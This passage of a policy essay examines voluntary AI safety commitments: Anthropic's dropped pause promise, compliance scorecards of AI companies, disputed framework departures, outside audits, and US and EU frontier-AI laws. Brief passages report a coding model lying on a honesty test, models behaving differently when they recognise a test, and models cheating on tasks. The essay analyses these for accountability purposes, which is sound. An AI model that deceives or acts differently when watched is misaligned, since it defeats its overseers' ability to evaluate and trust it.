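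Karnofsky's best evidence for this view is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company had publicly set a difficult but achievable goal of resisting jailbreaks that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Karnofsky says that many busy teams cooperated because of this goal, and that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved such strong protection. The next set of goals seemed to require security against state-backed attackers within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to achieve this without pausing development, perhaps for years. He says these goals put staff under enormous pressure to conclude that their models were not yet dangerous enough for the rules to apply, rather than motivating them to work harder.

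He also doubts that pausing alone would alert the world to the danger. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that a model would help somebody make a weapon. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused then might look deluded, and some rivals would see the pause as an opportunity. In the race model's terms, he thinks those rivals' enmity is high.

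Karnofsky preferred that Anthropic change its commitment early and explain why, rather than keep it and use the escape clause when it had to. This seemed more honest to him, and he argues that abandoning a commitment at the last moment would teach other companies that they can drop their own whenever keeping them is inconvenient.

### The critics' case

A commitment that a company can revise whenever it becomes expensive doesn't protect people in the situation where they wanted protection. Meanwhile, others may have relied on it. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who joined because of the supposed promise to pause gave the company years of work in return, and can't easily get them back. Legislators and campaigners may also have pressed less hard for a law because they thought one leading developer would stop by itself.

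Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments, complaining that the company had made this one seem more binding than it was. Williams and Freund also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will copy the weaker promise without the new risk reports and published safety goals. Their own first reaction was rather negative, but they came to think that admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They still think a company that considers regulation the only solution should lobby for it harder. Anthropic has since done more of this. Amodei has called for mandatory rules, and Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it won't.

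Karnofsky rejects the charge that Anthropic can revise its policy at will, noting that the change he started pushing for in February 2025 took a year. But outsiders can't rely on an internal process being slow. The board must approve any change and consult the trust, but the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it first had to meet that standard.

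Anthropic's published safety goals are even easier to change. The company moved the deadline for one group of experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September 2026, and in October it retired a goal on alignment while it considered a replacement. It gave reasons both times, so outsiders could at least judge them. Some of these changes may have been sensible, which is Karnofsky's point, but outsiders can't rely much on a goal that the company can retire.

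Events later in the year complicate both positions. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic therefore held back without a rule requiring it to. But the pause did not cover development, and Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

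Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. Rivals and governments would learn from a clear answer whether Anthropic objects to any pause or only to pausing alone. A conditional commitment to pause makes sense only in the second case.

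### Can anyone check the condition?

The dispute over Anthropic's promise matters less if nobody outside a company can tell when a condition applies. The clauses above depend on several kinds of fact:

| What the company has to establish | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| A rival has released a model above the threshold | Often, by testing the model |
| A rival will soon have such a model | Rarely, because unreleased models are secret |
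| The rival's safeguards against misuse are weaker | Partly, by trying to get around them |
| The rival's protection against theft is weaker | Hardly ever, without access to the rival |
| Lowering one's own safeguards won't add to the overall risk | No, because it is a forecast |
| The company has announced that it is using the clause | Yes |

Karnofsky writes that it is very hard for a company to learn the state of its competitors' safeguards and, to a significant extent, even how capable their models are. He therefore expects the appendix to do little good or harm and regards it mainly as a signal of intentions. METR could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold after spending 11 weeks inside the company, and an evaluator with no access to a rival would know far less about that rival's models.

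This weakens the critics' case for the old policy, because its escape clause depended on the same hidden facts, and Anthropic alone would have judged them. It also weakens the case for the new policy. If nobody can establish what rivals are doing, Anthropic's promises to delay may never take effect, whereas the old wording at least kept the strict safeguards in place until the company argued otherwise. Outsiders can't rely on the appendix for much, as the critics say, but Karnofsky is also right that they couldn't safely have relied on the old promise.

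Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees', could help check whether an escape clause applies. thezvi reports that they are getting less access than the companies promised, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator at one company also can't see what its rivals are doing, which the clause depends on too. A standard-setting body could send the same evaluators to several developers and have them report only whether each one meets the clause's condition. This would keep rivals from learning how far ahead or behind they are, since that knowledge could make the race worse.

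Until such an arrangement exists, a drafter can make an escape clause harder to abuse by tying it to a public event, such as the release of a named model. The clause can require the adopter to publish its evidence and wait, perhaps 30 days, before lowering any safeguards. It can also restore the old safeguards automatically after a few months unless an outside reviewer agrees that the rival is still a threat.

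The clause that lets adopters relax safeguards when rivals do not follow should also cover only the safeguards that a rival's behaviour makes less useful. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, an adopter's filters against misuse may stop few attackers, and there is some argument for relaxing them. But a competitor's carelessness does not make the adopter's own models less likely to escape control, so the adopter should keep its precautions against accidents whatever the competitor does. Delays are the hardest case, because they can reduce accidents but also let a more reckless company take the lead. If developers won't promise an unconditional delay, the drafter can at least require them to specify in advance which rival, and what conduct by that rival, would end it.

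## Checking whether signatories comply

Even a precisely worded promise does little if nobody finds out whether the company kept it. The White House commitments of 2023 came with no procedure for checking them. An outsider can still learn a good deal from public documents, in five steps:

1. **Turn each promise into questions with a yes-or-no answer.** Two people will rarely agree on whether a company "protects its model weights". They are more likely to agree on whether it runs a programme for detecting insider threats. Write down in advance what evidence would count as a yes, and which companies the question doesn't apply to.
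2. **Choose the sources and a closing date.** Companies' own publications are the fairest basis for comparing them, because each company decides what to publish. Journalists and leaks are better at exposing failures, but they cover famous companies more closely than obscure ones. Save a copy of every page, since companies move and delete them.
3. **Have two people score every question separately.** Each should note the passage that supports the answer. They can then discuss the answers on which they differ.
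4. **Let the company respond before publication.** It may point to a document you missed. Give it the point only if you can publish the evidence.
5. **Publish every answer with its source.** A reader who disagrees with one answer can then change it and recalculate the total.

### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method for the first comprehensive check of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping to the original wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They scored each of the 16 signatories on all 30 questions, giving a point only if the company's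 own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so even these questions required considerable judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

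The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the closing date, while the others had had at least 15 months. The averages for the separate commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
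| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government |
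| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The last row comes from the study's summary, but a table in the study shows Palantir with full marks for weight security. Using that score would raise the average for weight security to 23%, leave ten companies at zero, and hardly change the overall average.

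The automatic passes in the first row matter more. A company that earned 9 of the other 26 points would score 35% on those, but four automatic points for labelling raise its total to 13 out of 30, or 43%. A scorer should leave out questions that don't apply instead of counting them as successes.

Some companies had published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing something beyond what a company had already made public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The question of whether a company protects children was so broad that Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the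 detection of some child abuse.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also recommend matching commitments to what each company does, since some signatories that promised to secure model weights mostly don't develop models. Finally, they propose that each signatory publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it has done about each commitment. Anthropic already has a similar web page.

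### Not done or not disclosed?

A zero in this study can mean that the company didn't take the action being scored or that it took the action without disclosing it. The companies never promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. If the published claims are true, the scores are therefore lower limits on compliance.

Take a company with public proof of 53% of the items. If it did nothing else, it complied with 53% of them. If it secretly did everything else, it complied with 100%. Public documents alone can't narrow this range, but a spot audit can. Suppose an auditor checks some of the undisclosed items, chosen at random, and finds that the company has done 4 in 10 of them. The estimate is then:

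Compliance = share with public proof + share without it × share of those found done

Compliance = 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.4 = 0.72, or about 72%

With 30 questions, 53% means 16 items with proof and 14 without. How far the audit narrows the range depends on how many of the 14 the auditor checks:

| Undisclosed items checked | Found done | Possible range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 53% to 100% | None |
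| 5 | 2 | 60% to 90% | 72% |
| 10 | 4 | 67% to 80% | 72% |

In the last row, the auditor knows that the company has done 20 items and has not done 6, which leaves only 4 in doubt. The estimate depends on choosing the items at random, because a company that picks them itself will pick the ones it has done.

The auditor should also check a few of the items with public proof. If 1 in 10 of these were false, the estimate would fall from 72% to 67%.

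Some zeros in scorecards of this kind probably do reflect a lack of disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index relied on public information in 2023, but in 2024 its researchers began asking developers for reports. On average, each company then disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 items, and the average score rose from 37 to 58 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But companies are more willing to volunteer good news, so what they still withhold after being asked is probably less flattering.

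In the extreme case, weight security, companies averaged 17% when only publicly proven practices counted. Their true average could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, so we know almost nothing about how well they protect their models. They have a good reason for secrecy, because a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had disclosed each of the three practices they looked for, so the others could probably disclose more. An auditor could also confirm that the defences exist without publishing how they work.

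### Newer scorecards

The evidence in Wang and colleagues' study is now two years old, and the leading companies have since replaced their models and rewritten their safety frameworks. Newer scorecards measure other things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the text of the frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives seven experts' grades for companies' safety practices in general.

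| Scorecard | What it measures | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public proof that 16 companies kept the White House commitments | To the end of 2024 | 13% to 83%, average 53% |
| Wan and colleagues | How much 13 companies disclose about their data, computing power, models and users | 2025 | 14 to 95 out of 100, average 41 |
| Stelling and colleagues | How closely 12 frameworks follow risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power | Frameworks published before February 2026 | 8% to 34%, median 18% |
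| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies, as judged by the experts | To 3 June 2026 | F to C+ |

Only Wang and colleagues set out to measure whether companies kept a particular set of promises. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework on 65 criteria and gave less credit for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and still score badly because it had promised so little. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, although Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they scored. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so low scores were to be expected. They also calculated that a framework combining the best score on each criterion would reach 51%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

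The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts considered 37 indicators in six areas and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Their evidence was companies' public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, and it left out the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it.

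Some of the institute's indicators are unrelated to promises the companies made. One is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Other indicators give credit for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so using the grades as evidence that signatories are safer than other companies would be circular.

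The rankings vary considerably with what the researchers measure. IBM scored 53% on the White House commitments but 95 out of 100 for transparency. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' ratings but well behind it in the institute's. xAI did badly on all three scorecards that covered it, so its poor results are harder to attribute to the method.

Changes in scores over time can also mislead. The transparency index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the researchers updated the criteria in between. Some of the decline is real, since Wan and colleagues found companies that had stopped disclosing information they used to share, but the 17-point drop is not a reliable measure of its size.

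The scorecards aren't entirely independent of each other or of the companies. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, supplied the indicators for the institute's assessment of frameworks. It also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third in SaferAI's own ratings. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.

AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral responded to its last place by saying the index doesn't suit how it develops models, which anyone can download and modify. That is a reasonable objection to indicators such as whether safeguards are protected from later modification, but it doesn't explain why Mistral still hadn't published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

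### Compliance and effect

A company can comply with a commitment without changing its behavior. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments describe what their models can do, as they committed to, but Wang and colleagues note that they have an obvious market incentive to do so. They would almost certainly have done the same without the commitments.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Early signatories also scored higher: companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September.

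These two patterns largely overlap. The first seven companies to sign were the six that belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024, plus Inflection, which scored only 37%. One company isn't enough to settle the question, but Inflection's score doesn't support the idea that signing early made companies more careful. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The Forum's members may also have more safety staff and publish more. The same selection effect complicated the research on chemical companies.

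The study can't separate these explanations because it covers only signatories. Someone repeating it could ask the same questions about abstainers and record when each practice began. If a company was already paying outsiders to find flaws before it signed, the practice would count as compliance but not as an effect of signing. A practice that began soon after signing would be better evidence of an effect, especially if similar abstainers didn't adopt it at the same time.

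### Documented departures from frameworks

Failing to publish a promised safety framework is the clearest breach of a voluntary AI commitment and the easiest to check. Stelling and colleagues list six Seoul signatories that hadn't published theirs when the study ended: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.

It is harder to tell whether the other companies follow the frameworks they published. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) described implementation as sometimes mixed. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several alleged departures from them. She writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracked the Seoul commitments. The companies dispute her reading of the three cases below.

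| Company and date | What its framework required | What happened | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | No deployment of a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment for a model with "High" cyber capability | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first such model, and acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the requirement | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods |
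| Google, February 2026 | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | Google released an updated Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and published no new evaluations | Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further ones |

The xAI case is the most clear-cut because the framework set a numerical limit. The company's reply would be stronger if the framework had excluded coding models in advance. Gallagher also argues that lying is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit, but the score doesn't show whether xAI made the model more honest or only better at the test.

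OpenAI's case depends on the meaning of one sentence, which two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded was not ambiguous. Even under OpenAI's own reading, the company can't reliably tell when the safeguards become necessary, because it says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. Nobody outside the company has the authority to settle the dispute, but a standard-setting body could fill that role.

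The dispute with Google is a factual one about which model Deep Think was running on. A week after releasing the new Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that people used the newer model for seven days while Google cited the evaluation of its predecessor. This is plausible, but outsiders can't see which model a product runs on. A standard could prevent such disputes by requiring the company to state which model each release runs on and when that model was last evaluated.

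Outsiders would probably never have found some other lapses, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, which the company disclosed itself. Counting all known breaches alike penalises companies that look for their own mistakes and report them, so it makes sense to list self-reported breaches separately.

A company can also avoid a breach by changing its own rules. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. xAI had said it would share its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document on a model's abilities and safety tests.

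Changes to companies' promises to pause have attracted the most attention. The Future of Life Institute reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. These companies did not break their frameworks merely by rewriting them, so a checker should score each release against the text in force that day. The checker should also keep a separate record of every change and the company's reason for it, because a company could otherwise keep a perfect compliance record while steadily lowering its requirements.

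### What outside auditors can establish

An auditor with access to a company can answer many questions about its conduct that public documents leave open. With enough staff records and logs, the auditor can determine with some confidence who is able to open the files containing the model's weights, whether the company ran its tests before or after a release, and whether a filter was on for all the traffic it was supposed to cover.

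Questions about what a model can do are harder to answer. An evaluator who gets a model to write working malware has shown that it can, but if the evaluator fails, the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have needed better prompts or more time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about a model's behaviour in other settings from a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, said evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to systems of several agents.

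Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. This undermines tests of whether a model deceives people or breaks rules more than it undermines checks of a company's security.

Evaluations are still useful. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they don't do it to further a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, chair of an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluation results among the best available evidence about model safety. An auditor can reasonably report that a model showed no sign of a dangerous ability under specified tests, but not that the model is safe.

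How much even a good evaluator learns depends on access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. More time helps, but METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic showed that it doesn't guarantee an answer.

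Evaluators accept short deadlines because they have little choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate the terms. An evaluator that withdraws in protest learns nothing about the model, and the company may find a less demanding evaluator.

An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still depend on them in other ways. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it relies on them for early access to models and some free computing power, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms. Commercial firms may have stronger conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide it with embedded evaluators. Another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to sell its AI tools to businesses.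 Accenture referred NPR to press releases that didn't mention the possible conflict, and Anthropic didn't respond. Accenture could lose business if its evaluators wrote a critical report, though this doesn't show that they will be lenient.

The Accord's signatories are to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, but those auditors will have no agreed standard to follow. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors like her firm. The gap is real, though, and some of her remedies would cost little. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria and explain what they left out.

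AEF-1 fills part of the gap, because evaluators who follow it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. But it doesn't define what a safe company should have in place, so an audit's result still depends on which document the auditor uses. Anthropic, for example, has both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a thinner document that it wrote for California's law. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find the company in compliance with the thinner one, because she thinks Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

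The first reports under the Accord may therefore all be favourable, if the companies publish them at all. Before giving a verdict much weight, a reader should check which document the auditor assessed the company against, how many days the auditor had, and which systems it couldn't examine. The reader should also check what else the auditor sells to the company and whether the company could change the report before anyone else saw it.

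## Turning a voluntary standard into law

Companies can decline to adopt even the best-audited voluntary standard. Legislatures and courts can take that choice away, often by using the standard's own text. A legislature can require everyone to follow a common practice, or require each company to follow the framework it has published. It can also let companies use a standard to prove that they meet a broader duty, or to defend themselves in court. Even without a new law, a judge can use a standard to decide what counts as reasonable care, and a consumer-protection agency can act against a company that breaks a public promise.

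### Making companies keep their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) combines the first two methods. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which the leading companies were already doing, and to comply with it. Incomplete adoption was part of the stated reason for the law. The legislature found that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers" reported enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same finding.

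The California law has two levels. The first applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

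A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. If the developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The law sets no minimum strictness for the framework. A company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, so it could set a very high threshold and comply easily. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Since a company can be fined for breaking the promises in its framework, it has a reason to promise little. Anthropic's separate, thinner document for California fits this pattern, although a company may have other reasons to keep a legal document short. A legislature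 could reduce the problem by setting a few minimum requirements for every framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, uses the same thresholds as the laws in California and New York. The table compares these laws with two newer California laws on auditors and with the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Who must comply | From when | Maximum penalty |
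|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, for Illinois | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in New York |
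| California SB 813 | Auditors that want a state designation | 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling or conducting the AI audits it covers | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

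The state laws also apply to companies that never signed a voluntary text. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, in effect every major frontier developer in the world. But a company with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue has only the basic duties, and a state may find it hard to collect a fine from a foreign company with no American office.

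The American fines are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine would be 0.002% of revenue. Such a company might decide that breaking its framework was worth the fine, as some large brokerages reportedly do with FINRA's rules. It would probably worry more about the bad publicity from a lawsuit.

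### Requiring an audit

Before Illinois passed its law, the law firm Akerman pointed out that California and New York had no clear way to verify that a developer was following its framework. Illinois added a way to check by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

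These rules fill several gaps in the White House Accord. The Illinois law bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the auditor's fee depend on the result of the audit. It is less clear whether the ban on financial interests would cover a consulting firm that sells the developer's products to its own clients, as Accenture does with Anthropic's.

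The auditor mainly checks whether the company has a compliant framework and follows it. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass, much as a chemical plant could satisfy Responsible Care's certifiers without reducing its waste. The audit is also annual, so a company may release several models between audits. None of the three states requires an outsider to examine a model before release, though the report that accompanies a new model must specify how far outside evaluators were involved, if at all.

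California has started with the auditors instead. The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their expertise and independence, but developers don't have to hire a designated organization. An earlier version, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created both minimum and advanced safety standards, similar to the ambition tiers discussed earlier, but the final law has no such tiers.

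The other law, AB 1405, is stricter with auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it will forbid unregistered people to sell or conduct the audits it covers and require registered auditors to meet independence standards. But it doesn't require registration until 2029, about two years after the first auditors under the Accord are due to start work.

### Using a standard to show compliance

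Companies that sign the EU's code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has the same duties under the Act but must use other adequate means to prove to the European Commission that it complies, which is harder.

Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. The authorities must treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a body such as CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request and that the EU then formally recognises. The code doesn't carry this presumption, so it gives companies less protection. It was meant to fill the gap until harmonised standards existed.

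The American state laws have a similar arrangement for federal rules. If California or New York designates a federal law or guidance document as equivalent, a developer can report safety incidents under that document instead of under the state's rules. Illinois extends this option to all the requirements of its act, but only if the federal text also requires equivalent independent audits. In each state, a developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal text breaks state law. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become enforceable against developers that choose to rely on it.

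A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows a recognised standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, for example, a business that reasonably follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. A safe harbour rewards companies for adopting a standard without forcing them to, but a weak standard could protect careless companies.

Under SB 813, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. A developer can use the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that it was inadequate. This is a sensible compromise while auditing methods are poor, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit than they would have if it were conclusive.

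### Reasonable care and broken promises

Courts can hold companies to a good practice even if most of the industry ignores it. The best-known American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Only one tug company routinely supplied radios, but the court still held the owners responsible because the equipment was cheap and plainly useful. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device.

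A partly adopted AI standard could have the same effect by showing that a precaution is available and affordable. Injured people would still have to prove that the missing precaution caused their loss, which may be hard with AI. Courts also rule only after the damage is done, and no company can compensate everyone after a large enough catastrophe. Negligence law is therefore more useful against frequent, moderate harms than against the disasters that frontier safety standards are mainly meant to prevent.

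Consumer-protection law covers companies that break their promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has often done so over privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook agreed to an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. This method works slowly because a first broken promise usually leads to an order rather than a large fine.

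The FTC would also have to show that a safety pledge was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. The state laws are more direct, because they forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

Rules against false promises don't apply to companies that make no promises. If these are the only rules, companies have a reason to avoid making promises. Lists that shame only pledge-breakers create the same incentive. Laws like SB 53 avoid this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

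### The FRONTIER Act and federal pre-emption

A federal law could replace the state laws. The main candidate in late 2026 was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Obernolte introduced the act on 23 July. In mid-September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December.

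According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft would have required large developers to publish a framework and, every six months, hire a licensed independent auditor with full access to their records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have overseen the system with $300 million over three years.

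In exchange, the draft would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models. This federal pre-emption would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and the federal audit and transparency rules would expire at the same time. States could still regulate how people use AI. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". California's law already gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

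Supporters of preemption want to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as Representative Erin Houchin puts it in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, replies in the same article that state lawmakers have often protected the public when Congress was unable to act. Differences between state laws are less of a problem for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three state frontier safety laws share most of their definitions and wording. But later states may not copy them so closely.

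Earlier attempts at pre-emption did badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws they considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the order, and Broadband Breakfast reported in June that the effort had stalled in the courts.

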